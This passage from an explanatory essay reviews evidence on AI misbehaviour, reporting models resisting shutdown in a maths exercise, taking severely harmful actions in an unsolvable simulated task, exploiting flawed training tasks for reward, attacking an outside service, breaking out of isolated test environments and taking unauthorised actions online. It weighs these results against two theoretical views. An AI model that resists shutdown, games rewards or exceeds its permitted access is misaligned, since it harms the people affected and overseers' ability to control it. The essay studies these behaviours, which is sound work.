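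Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight in the four cases. It then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conditions, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

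In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its training tasks, earning reward without doing the work as intended. In a simulated attack based on an incident at another company, this version attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that learning to exploit flawed tasks is also the main reason its models differ in how often they try to break out of restricted environments.

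There were other incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain that case.

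### Which predictions held up

The random-draw view predicted that AlphaGo Zero would not try to gain computing power or avoid shutdown, and it has not. This is only weak evidence for the view, because the network has no way to try either.

The language models are a more informative test, and the 2018 author's predictions did worse on it. The author expected agents to resist shutdown only if training had included that situation, and then only in the scenario where they had learned to resist. Yet three leading models resisted shutdown in a maths exercise that they had probably never seen in training. Rewarding them for finishing many different tasks despite obstacles was enough to produce this, even without any reward for avoiding shutdown, because the shutdown notice was another obstacle.

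The directed-optimisation view better explains both this and the rise in forbidden shortcuts when nothing else works. But its strong form predicts that capable systems seek resources and survival by default, and researchers have found less than that. Two of the ten models in the office tasks never took a shortcut, clear instructions removed most of the resistance to shutdown, and the worst incidents came from models that were still trying to finish their assigned exercise.
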